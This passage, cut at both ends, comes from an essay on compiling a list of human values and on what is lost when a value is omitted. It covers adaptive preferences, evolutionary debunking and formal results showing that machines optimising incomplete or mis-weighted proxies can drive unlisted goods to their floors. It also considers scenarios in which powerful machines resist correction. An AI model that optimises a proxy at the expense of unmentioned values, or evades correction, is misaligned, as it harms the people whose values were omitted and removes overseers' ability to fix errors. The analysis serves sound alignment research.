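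The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering". Goodin (2010) argues in *Laundering preferences* that a morality that considers only how far people get what they want can't distinguish between feeding a starving man and indulging his sadism. Part of his solution is that people launder their own preferences, since they tend to hold back demands in public debate that they couldn't defend to others. The advantage is that no official has to decide whose wishes are perverse. But what people can defend in public depends on what their public will tolerate. Bentham kept his essay to himself, and a man who loved men in 1785 would have had even more reason to say nothing, so a filter that kept only publicly defensible wishes would have removed his wishes.

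### Preferences that hardship has shaped

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argued that people often stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. He thought such preferences were a poor basis for judging how well a society treats its members. He distinguished them from the preferences of people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do.

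Amartya Sen had evidence of how far this adaptation can go. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. About 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, whose lives were generally harder. Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until they learned about their condition from a government programme.

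Elster's test depends on how a preference arose, so it also flags much ordinary contentment. Suppose a man wanted to be a concert pianist, wasn't good enough, and became a music teacher. At first he consoled himself by finding fault with concert life, but twenty years later he loves teaching. His love began as sour grapes, yet it would be strange to leave it off a list of his values. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke notes that one can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference, and argues that changing the preference sometimes seems right.

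Nussbaum judges a preference by its content. If something is on her list of central capabilities, a person's contentment without it does not show that they can do without it. This gives the right answer about clean water. But many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and some deaf people value being deaf. A compiler who applied the list strictly might dismiss these statements as adaptation to their circumstances. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that this verdict depends on first assuming that disability makes a life worse, which is what the disabled person denies.

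Perhaps the compiler could ask whether people would keep a preference if they had more options. The music teacher probably would, and the women in Andhra Pradesh did not keep theirs once they knew more. But a woman of seventy who has spent her life in seclusion might decline to leave even if she could, and her refusal would not show whether she valued seclusion or had too little time left to get used to anything else.

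### Values that evolution explains

If someone discovered that her belief about where baobab trees grow came from a pill designed to produce it, she should stop relying on the belief, although it might happen to be true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use this example to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. The premises of such an argument are that natural selection shaped a certain value and that natural selection does not track what is really valuable. If both are true, the fact that people hold the value is no longer much evidence that it is correct.

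Dale and Saad consider what these arguments imply for the values that people give to AI systems. They report that philosophers have used them against retribution, egoism, and favouring one's own species. A compiler could also use them as a filter, but it is hard to keep the filter from removing too much. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system that learns to reject the preference for one's own species because it comes from tribal instincts. The system might then reject other things that come from the same instincts, perhaps including people's warranted belief that their friends and family matter.

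Natural selection explains parents' love for their children no less plausibly than it explains hostility to strangers. Anyone who counts the love as a value but not the hostility needs a further reason for treating them differently. That reason might be that love survives reflection better, or that it does more good. Either may be right, but the case for excluding hostility would then rest on that reason rather than on the evolutionary argument.

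Evolutionary debunking arguments are about what is worth valuing. A mother who learns how evolution explains her love for her son still loves him, so a record of what moves her should still include that love. The arguments affect a record of what she would endorse only if learning about evolution would change her mind. Debunking can also lengthen a list of values because, as Dale and Saad point out, people who become less confident in their present moral views may have to take seriously some views they had dismissed.

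### Is there a rational self to consult?

When someone's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists try to correct the errors by working out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues think this assumes that every person contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no evidence that such an agent exists.

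Infante and colleagues support this with a man called Joe, who eats in a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, an enormous memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how the fruit would affect his health, but he feels drawn to whichever is in front, as Joe does. Infante and colleagues argue that if his knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking the one in front. His choice may therefore depend on the layout of the counter even when he makes no errors.

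Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions this critique. He thinks one can say what Joe would prefer without supposing there is an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts show that he would rather have fruit. In a rejoinder also called *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues describe Joe regretting the cake in front of a mirror. If he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might equally have regretted the fruit. Asking Joe which mood represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

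Hausman's example works best if Joe's regrets are consistent, as the smoker's might be, while the mirror example works best if they conflict. Neither paper shows how many people are like the Joe at the mirror.

Another way to defend purification is to define Joe's corrected preferences as those of the person most similar to him whose attitudes are all consistent with one another. This requires no inner agent, since the consistent person is only a standard for comparison. But two such people may be equally similar to Joe, one who always takes cake and one who always takes fruit. Requiring consistency also doesn't exclude a sadist whose attitudes are all consistent.

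Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees that it is unrealistic to assume everyone has consistent preferences hidden in their mind. But merely hypothetical preferences may not reflect what a person cares about now. If she already knew everything in print, she might not want to read, but reading may still matter to her now, when she lacks that knowledge.

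Thoma instead defends a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed. It first excludes clear mistakes, such as a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoiding a mince pie because he thinks it contains meat. It then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone's choice between chocolate and a banana depends on where the cafeteria puts them, the method leaves the two unranked. The method doesn't require people to have a hidden ranking. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question.

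The method works well for Joe but less well for the smoker. She buys cigarettes every day, so smoking ranks above abstinence unless the compiler discards her purchases as mistakes. To do that, the compiler has to decide that craving impairs her judgment, while a market researcher might see only a strong taste for tobacco.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are uncontroversially mistakes, such as picking the more expensive tariff when two suppliers sell identical electricity. They would also accept adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model, provided nobody claimed to have discovered preferences that people already had.

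Their objection undermines an inventory's weights more than its entries. Joe in the cafeteria and Joe at the mirror both care about his health and about the pleasure of eating cake, so both values belong on the list. Neither Joe thinks a food's place at the front of the counter matters in itself. If the objection is right, the compiler can't find one correct way to weigh his health against that pleasure.

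### Retribution, purity and partiality

Some candidates are harder to classify than a place on the counter because even people who understand them well disagree about whether they are values or errors.

Retribution is the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if their suffering prevents nothing. Kant thought that a society about to dissolve should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. Many people who would never go that far would still object if a war criminal lived out his days in luxury, even if nobody ever learned of it. In 2002, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson reported that the sentences people chose depended on how much an offender seemed to deserve, and much less on facts about deterrence. This suggests that retribution motivates people. P. F. Strawson argued that resentment is part of treating others as responsible adults, and that someone who never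 felt it would be managing people as one manages a difficult animal.

Critics can explain the same evidence without supposing that anyone deserves to suffer. A reputation for taking revenge would have protected our ancestors from attack, so evolution would have favoured vengeful feelings anyway. If the critics are right, people who follow a list of values that includes retribution will cause pain for no good reason.

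The cost model doesn't settle the dispute, because how bad each error seems depends on the moral views that the two sides disagree about. A compiler who gives retribution a 15 per cent chance of being a value should include it if she thinks an omission is nine times as bad as a false inclusion. If she thinks needless suffering is so bad that a false inclusion is nine times as bad as an omission, she should exclude retribution even if its chance is 70 per cent. But a retributivist would reply that letting the guilty escape is just as serious as needless suffering. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for including retribution is 50 per cent.

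Purity covers reactions to things that seem degrading or disgusting even when they hurt nobody. Liberty Fund (2024) discusses a harmless violation of a coma patient's boundaries and asks whether people who are still troubled by it are expressing more than "ickiness". It suggests that a utilitarian could still object on the basis of the patient's informed preferences. A defender of purity might reply that the act was wrong because it degraded the patient, whatever she preferred.

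But people have felt the same disgust about interracial marriage, sex between men, and eating with members of a lower caste. Someone compiling the description could replace "purity" with "consent" and "bodily integrity", which would cover the coma patient and exclude the caste rules. Many secular readers would think this an obvious improvement, but a devout person who keeps dietary laws alone at home would find one of her central values missing.

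Partiality to one's own group is the most awkward case, since almost everyone accepts some of it. Bernard Williams thought that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning has "one thought too many" if he stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose his wife. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution discredits egoistic values but not universal benevolence. A person who accepted this might still favour her family, but only because children do better when somebody in particular looks after them.

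Most people would count loyalty to family as a value, but not loyalty to race. One defense of this distinction is that families share a life, while members of a race merely resemble one another. Loyalty to a nation or a religion is somewhere in between, which is why people disagree about it. Deciding which loyalties count as values takes a moral judgment, which a fuller description of people's loyalties won't provide.

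### The search for a neutral filter

Voorhoeve writes that many political philosophers would like an account of welfare to include what each person wants for herself and, as far as is reasonable, to avoid treating one view of the good life as superior to another. Richard Arneson proposed to do this by counting only the preferences a person would have for her own life if she were ideally rational. But this restriction would exclude a person's wish that strangers be free, and someone who thinks her life is about other people might not accept it as neutral.

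Tests that avoid moral language also fail to separate values from other desires. A consistency test would count a methodical sadist's desires as values. Asking what people would want if they were fully informed raises the same problems as the ideal advisor, and a majority vote in 1688 would have excluded the Germantown protest's opposition to slavery. Observing behaviour doesn't provide a standard either, because Mindermann and Armstrong showed that the same behaviour fits many different combinations of wants and errors.

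Using no filter is also a choice about which wishes count. It gives a sadist's wish some of the weight that would otherwise go to his victim's wish to be left alone, and the victim could reasonably ask who made that choice.

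## How much is lost when a value is left out?

How much is lost depends on which value is missing and what people do with the list, although the compiler's model assigned the same loss of nine units to every value she missed. A reader may not mind if an archive omits "adventure", but if a hospital works from a list that omits "not being in agony", its patients could suffer terribly. Yudkowsky thinks the loss would be close to total if a very powerful machine pursued an incomplete list and nobody could correct it.

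### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that unless the future is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". His main example is boredom, meaning people's wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks this one. It works out the single best experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

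Yudkowsky gives two similar cases. One mind values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible, and he says that only some omissions would be this destructive.

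Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind might not find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is a peculiarity of how evolution built us. An efficient searcher explores only while it is likely to gain from exploring. Someone who wanted only the best possible dinners would try restaurants until further trials weren't worth the trouble, then go to the same one every night. A mind that worked this way wouldn't try to repair itself, because by its own standards nothing would be wrong.

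The essay relies on Yudkowsky's earlier posts for most of its supporting argument, and three examples can't show how common such omissions are. People also disagree about the examples. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including friends of his, would accept a future of repeated bliss or of perfect experiences in experience machines. For them, little would be lost if boredom or contact with reality were left out.

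### Why a small error might grow

Carlsmith also looks for a general argument that small errors are ruinous. The closest he has found is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a proxy, meaning a simplified stand-in for what people value, agrees fairly well with their real values among familiar options. A powerful machine searches far beyond those options, where the agreement may break down. If it does, a very high proxy score is no evidence of real value, and the option with the highest score is likely to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, most of which are worth nothing to anybody.

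Carlsmith says this isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. A simple case shows how much depends on that. Let each option's proxy score be its true value plus an error, all measured from the average option:

$$\tilde U = U + E$$

If true values and errors are unrelated and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any high score is true value. Searching a million options instead of a hundred finds a higher score and, on average, more true value. But if errors are usually small and very occasionally enormous, the top-scoring option among a million almost certainly ranks first because of an enormous error, and its true value is probably no better than average.

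The argument also applies to differences between people. With unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss to get the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while a negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering, might prefer it empty. If every small difference in values were ruinous, people would have to see everyone else as a threat, and even their own future selves if a book slightly changed their minds. Carlsmith finds this hard to accept. He thinks plenty of people would make a far better future than an indifferent machine, and that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining one agent with complete control.

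### Learned descriptions

Katja Grace, in *but exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that Yudkowsky's kind of omission is typical. In his examples, a person writes down what matters and forgets something, which she compares to describing a face by hand and forgetting the nostrils. Software that learns from many pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but it seldom leaves out nostrils, and most of the faces it produces look very much like faces. She expects software that learned about human flourishing from many examples to capture it much more closely than a written definition would. She suggests that even a written definition might be quite good if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

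This is encouraging, since a snapshot would supply the examples. But Grace's comparison is about typical faces. A machine that pursues a learned description searches for whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring picture may not be a face at all. A commenter on her post expected any such machine to find "bugs" in its model of human morality. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a similar problem in image classification, where a network can seem to perform well until someone looks for images it gets wrong, using the same kind of search that trained it. One proposed remedy is to train the network against such attacks.

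Grace's other objection is that the loss depends on how fast AI systems gain influence. If they gain it gradually, people can modify them, replace them or change their roles. The result then depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain power. She points out that companies and political processes already pursue aims that differ from most people's, while law and social pressure restrain them. Whether people could correct AI systems fast enough is an empirical question, and neither her analogy nor Yudkowsky's examples can settle it.

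### One wrong state

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a description can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible outcome. In their example, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. There are four possible settings:

| Setting | Value to people | Value in the description |
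|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The description is exactly right about three settings, but a machine that picks the highest score will crash the trains.

In general, if a test limits the share of states a description may get wrong but allows even one error, some description that passes it is catastrophic. This holds when there are finitely many states, they are not all equally good, and people regard none of them as perfect. A description is catastrophic if pursuing it ever harder brings the expected value to people down to the lowest possible, whatever method of pursuit the machine uses. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a description could be correct about more than 99.9999 per cent of them and still be catastrophic.

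The condition is looser if people regard some states as perfect and their values distinguish at least three levels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states are perfect. A description is then catastrophic only if it underrates all 50 and overrates a terrible state, which takes at least 51 errors. If even one perfect state kept the top rating, a machine might choose that state.

Allowing a small tolerance at each state doesn't help if the test still permits larger errors in a tiny fraction of cases. For a world that varies continuously, Cross and colleagues construct their bad description by adding a very thin spike to people's real values at the worst state. The spike can be thin enough for the description to pass any such test.

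A limit on the size of every error would help much more. Suppose the description is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state. Let $s^*$ be the best state and $\hat s$ the one the description ranks highest. Then

$$U(\hat s) \ge \tilde U(\hat s) - \varepsilon \ge \tilde U(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

If no error in the description exceeds $\varepsilon$, the machine's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best. At the junction, a description with no error above 0.05 would always send both trains straight. So a description with small errors everywhere can be much safer than one with a single large error and no others, but nobody can check every state of the world to rule out a large error.

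Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic descriptions exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. They call the spiked description unnatural, and expect the most natural descriptions that pass a strict test to serve people well. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each description. Assuming that training favours simple descriptions isn't enough to determine these probabilities, because the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, as it did for Mindermann and Armstrong.

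### What happens to the attributes nobody mentioned

Leaving out a value is a more specific error than giving a wrong score, and it is easier to predict what a machine will do as a result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with $L$ attributes, and people want more of each one. A state $s$ gives the amount of each attribute, and $U(s)$ is the state's value to people. Resources are scarce, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and more of any attribute uses up more resources. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum, $b_i$.

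People give the machine a proxy that mentions only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy score is as high as it can go. The model has no other assumptions about how the machine does this.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

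Suppose, using invented starting figures, that the two measured attributes begin at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The total is 18. The machine might first raise the measured pair to 5 each while the other pair falls to 5 each, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the machine continues until the measured attributes are at about 7.1 each and the others are at zero. The total is then about 14.1.

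Theorem 1 says that this always happens to whatever the proxy omits. If the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, and the world settles at some state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k$$

If diversity were still above its floor, the machine could raise its proxy score by reducing diversity a little and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so it would not have finished optimizing.

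This assumes that cutting any attribute frees resources for the others. But a dairy farmer who cares only about milk will still keep his cows fairly healthy, because sick cows give less. He would lose that reason if someone found a way to make milk without cows.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad. People might not mind losing all the diversity if they gained enough revenue. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. It calls optimization "$u$-costly" if pursuing the proxy to its limit eventually leaves people with a value of $u$ or less. The condition is that, for every $u$, the set

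$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep going in any direction for ever without either running out of resources or falling below $u$. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every $u$, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is some level $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$. In other words, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, pursuing the proxy will make people as badly off as one cares to specify.

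The proof starts from all possible states that are worth at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If attribute $k$ can fall further in that state, the machine can take a little from it and give the resources to something the proxy measures. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least $u$. So a machine that keeps raising the proxy score must eventually move to states worth less than $u$ and stay there.

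### Happiness without beauty

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses a smaller world to examine these theorems. It has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the value of a state is $x + y$. The possible states are those where

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \quad x \ge 0, \quad y \ge 0$$

The best state has equal amounts of happiness and beauty, about 3.32 each, for a total of about 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy counts only happiness, the machine raises happiness, $x$, to its maximum of $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$. Beauty falls to zero, so the total is also about 4.25.

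Whether this counts as a disaster depends on where the world started. People lose about 1.75 if it started at $(3, 3)$, with a total of 6. They gain about 0.25 if it started at $(2, 2)$, with a total of 4, even though the machine has destroyed all the beauty.

Neth's first criticism of the compactness condition comes from the second case. This world satisfies the condition, but pursuing the proxy from $(2, 2)$ does no harm because beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, the final total would be about 3.29 and people would end up worse off. If it could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.68. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, but the actual floors may not be that low.

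His second criticism is that the condition excludes reasonable accounts of value. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose no state can score below 0. Then every affordable state scores at least 0, and without the floors the affordable states go on for ever, since having less of something never costs more. To show that the same harm can still occur, Neth replaces the score $x + y$ with

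$$\sigma(x+y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks every state exactly as before, and the machine still ends up in the same corner.

The condition does correctly identify some harmless omissions. In another of Neth's examples, people can have any $x$ and $y$ that add up to no more than 5, and value is $x + 2y$. Maximizing a proxy that counts only $y$ means giving up a unit of $x$ for each extra unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much. People benefit from every exchange, however low $x$ is allowed to go.

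Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is best for people, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Pursuing the proxy to the end then can't produce a best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present. Pursuing the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions hold from $(3, 3)$, but only Minimal Balance holds from $(2, 2)$.

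Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that counts publications might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but it would be worse off if its papers had no significance, however many it published. This seems right, but everyone in the department already knows they care about significance. A compiler worried about values she hasn't thought of can't ask whether the world would be worse without them.

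Neither condition measures the size of the loss. On the original scale, the machine takes people from 6 to about 4.25 when it starts at $(3, 3)$. On the scale from 0 to 1, it takes them from about 0.998 to 0.986. Both conditions hold on both scales because the ranking of states is the same, but the second loss looks trivial. Neth defines two measures of loss for people who accept a particular scale. Ideal proxy loss compares the result with the best state, and is about 2.40 on the original scale. Actual proxy loss compares the result with the starting point. He also stresses that these are long-run results, so they don't predict how soon a helpful proxy will turn harmful.

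### Naming every value and weighing them wrongly

Even a proxy that includes beauty is dangerous if it gives beauty a badly wrong weight. Cross and colleagues study descriptions that include every attribute and score higher when any of them increases, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They imagine a machine that runs a restaurant's kitchen, with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. There is a description that rewards both but still leads the machine to serve as many meals as it can and give up satisfaction completely.

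The theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the possible states are bounded, then for any point on the frontier there is a description that names every attribute and under which that point is the single best state. So the worst outcome of giving a machine a description that names every attribute is the frontier point people like least. That may still be far better than the worst possible state, because the machine won't waste anything.

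The theorem allows the weights to be wrong by any amount, so it doesn't show that small mistakes are ruinous. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, the true weights are equal. If the proxy counts happiness double, $2x + y$, the machine chooses about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The total is about 6.47, less than 3 per cent below the best possible. The machine gives up all the beauty only when the proxy gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty, and then the result is the same as leaving beauty out.

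Mistakes do less harm in this world because each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. Where the exchange rate stays constant, a small mistake about weights can move the machine from one extreme to the other. How much people lose then depends on whether they mind extremes, which a sum of attributes can't represent.

### When values multiply

Suppose that people in Neth's world valued happiness multiplied by beauty, $xy$, instead of the sum. The best state would be the same and would score about 11. The proxy that counts only happiness would still lead the machine to the same corner, but because people's values now combine differently, that corner would score 4.25 × 0 = 0.

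Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that the value of the future may depend on factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and that lacking one could remove much of the value of the others. A future of happy, free, identical clones could therefore fall far short of the best because it lacks diversity. A person's life can be similar. Someone may have money, friends and work she loves, but severe depression can take away most of the good they bring her.

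With many factors, even good scores multiply to a poor result. Ten factors at 0.9 have an average of 0.9, but their product is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If one of the ten falls to zero, the average is still 0.81 and the product is zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by drawing each factor at random between 0 and 1. Their figures are consistent with five factors. The average future scores about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. On these assumptions, about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as that one.

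A mixed formula may fit Yudkowsky's examples better, since he thinks that only some omissions are fatal. For instance,

$$V = c \times n \times (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_8)$$

where $c$ is the amount of conscious experience, $n$ is novelty, and the other eight terms are goods such as music and friendship. Without consciousness or novelty there is nothing left. If the eight goods are equally plentiful, losing one of them costs an eighth.

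One reason to doubt the product model is that the factors are probably not independent. For example, a society that treats animals well may be more likely to treat digital minds well. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average future would be worth one-sixth instead of one thirty-second, and about 13 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile. Another reason is that the result depends on how the factors are divided. If "happiness", scored at 0.9, is split into two factors, each should score about 0.95 so that their product stays about 0.9. Scoring both at 0.9 would make the future seem worse merely because the list is longer.

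Factors might also be negative. A future full of torture is worse than an empty one, but a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never fall below zero. Allowing negative factors doesn't fix the model, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Nine factors at 0.9 and one at −0.9 give −0.35, which may be reasonable, but changing a second factor to −0.9 brings the result back up to 0.35. Harms need a different rule, and an omission that allowed them could make the future worse than an empty one.

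The meaning of the numbers raises another difficulty. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and an extremely good future at 1, and define the values in between by gambles on those two outcomes. If a future with ten factors at 0.9 is worth 0.35, people should give it up for a 36 per cent chance of the extremely good future and a 64 per cent chance of extinction, but few would. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious when stated this way. They suggest that intuition may be a poor guide, because people tend to think that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, and raise their expectations once they have it.

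They also reach a similar conclusion without the product model, by asking which moral views count a wide range of futures as nearly the best. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources don't, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and a wonderful civilisation that stayed in ours would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Some views put a low limit on how much good humanity can add and count goods and harms separately, so a tiny share of harm across a vast civilisation can remove most of the value. They find one kind of view that is easier to satisfy, on which goods and harms cancel out before the limit applies, but they think it has other implausible consequences.

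This claim is about falling short of the best possible future, which Neth calls ideal proxy loss. A future could lose nearly all of its possible value and still be far better than the present. Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim, that almost nothing of worth would remain, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument only partly supports it.

### A swamp that nobody visits

How much is lost when a value is left out therefore depends on facts outside the list. Frankena's list has no entry for leaving an ugly, unvisited swamp alone. A county council that worked from his list would drain the swamp only if doing so served a value on the list, for instance by making room for houses. If the land were useless for anything else, the council would have no reason to drain it, and nothing would be lost by the omission.

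If the council drained the swamp, most residents would probably see this as the loss of one good thing among many. They could also complain before the next swamp was drained, and vote for another council. The loss would be much greater if they thought a county without wild places was hardly worth living in, because the new houses could not then make up for it.

If a machine could rearrange the whole planet, accepted no correction and pursued the same list for long enough, it would take the land, water and energy from everything that was neither on the list nor needed for the listed goods. Whether this left people worse off than they are today would depend on how much the unlisted things mattered to them, and the list doesn't include that information.

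## How should one use a description that may be incomplete?

Anyone who acts on a list of values must act without knowing what is missing from it. The Americans who drafted the Bill of Rights faced this problem in 1789 and added a sentence about the rights they had left out.

### Writing down that there is more

The United States Constitution originally had no general list of individual rights. Its supporters, the Federalists, argued that the national government had only the powers the Constitution gave it, so a list of things it couldn't do was unnecessary. Constitution Annotated's *Ninth Amendment* (2022) explains that they also feared people would conclude that a right missing from such a list had no protection.

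James Madison, who wanted a bill of rights, called this one of the most plausible arguments he had heard against one. He answered it with a clause that became the Ninth Amendment, under which a list of some rights "shall not be construed to deny or disparage others retained by the people". His first draft, in *James Madison Speech in the US House of Representatives* (8 June 1789), also ruled out reading the list as expanding the government's powers.

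The Ninth Amendment rules out inferring that a right is unprotected because it isn't listed, but it doesn't name any other right. Lawyers still disagree about whether it does anything more. In 1947 the Supreme Court reasoned that if the Constitution grants the government a power, a Ninth Amendment objection to its use must fail. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Court struck down a ban on contraceptives for married couples and cited the Ninth Amendment alongside several listed rights. Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote that refusing to protect a fundamental right merely because the list omits it would violate the amendment. Justice Potter Stewart thought the amendment stated only a truism. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in 2000 that refusing to deny other rights is far from affirming any of them, and even further from letting judges decide what they are.

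Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee in 1987, compared the Ninth Amendment to a text with an ink blot on it, in testimony quoted in Barnett's *A Ninth Amendment for Today's Constitution*. He didn't think judges could use the amendment without knowing what it meant. *Of Inkblots and Originalism* (Lash 2008) argues that later historical evidence has vindicated Bork. *The Ninth Amendment* (Barnett 2006) disagrees about the history and concludes that unlisted natural rights should get the same protection as listed ones. The Court has generally treated the amendment as a rule for reading the Constitution, without finding any particular right in it.

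A compiler of human values could add a similar sentence to stop an official from arguing that the swamp doesn't matter because it isn't on the list. But Goldberg and Scalia could both accept that a list was incomplete and still disagree about who may add to it, so the compiler would also have to specify who may. The sentence also does little for people whom nobody in power is willing to hear. The Ninth Amendment, for example, freed none of the about 700,000 slaves counted in the 1790 census.

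### Gaps in contracts

Contracts leave things out too, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention several causes, including drafting errors, terms that would be hard to enforce, and the cost of thinking through every case. They cite a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield that connects the economics of incomplete contracts with the problem of giving goals to AI systems.

Suppose a woman hires a painter, and their contract specifies the walls, the colour and the price but doesn't mention her piano. A competent painter would cover the piano anyway. If he didn't, and dripped paint on it, a court could hold him responsible, because English law treats contracts like this one as including a promise of reasonable care and skill. The contract works because the woman, the painter and the court share norms that fill its gaps.

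A list of values could rely on norms in the same way, by adding "and otherwise behave as decent people would expect". This is a pointer, so whoever follows it has to find out what decent people expect. A machine would have to learn this from people, which requires normative assumptions. Outside norms also fill only gaps where a society already has views. If a Roman landowner's contract with his farm manager didn't mention how to treat the slaves, Roman custom would have filled the gap.

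### Leaving everything else alone

When nobody knows whether something matters, one can try to leave it as it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 describes a machine that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level. Its proxy scores the other attributes as people would score them at that level:

$$\tilde U(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K^{(0)})$$

Here $s_J$ stands for the mentioned attributes and $s_K^{(0)}$ for the starting levels of the unmentioned ones. The proxy score then equals the true value of every state the machine can reach, so any gain in the proxy raises the true value equally.

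In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, suppose the machine starts at $(3, 3)$, with a total of 6, and has to keep beauty at 3. It can raise happiness to $\log_2 12 \approx 3.58$, for a total of about 6.58. This is close to the best possible total of 6.64, and much better than the 4.25 it reaches when it is free to sacrifice beauty.

But someone can hold beauty constant only if they know it is one of the things to preserve. The only sure way to protect values that nobody has identified is to hold everything constant, which would stop the council from building any houses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the total amount of change. In 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing how the world would probably turn out with and without an AI system, and penalising the system for large differences.

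Any such total depends on how one counts changes. Draining a swamp alters one small patch of land, while a storm can move billions of grains of sand on a beach. The storm might be the bigger change if one counts displaced objects, and saying that the swamp matters more is already a judgment about value. Some changes are large by almost any measure, so a crude limit could still prevent the worst losses, but it would also penalise curing a common disease, because that changes a great deal.

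### Revising the list along the way

People can also let a machine pursue an incomplete list for a while, then look at the results and change the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this is safe. They define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

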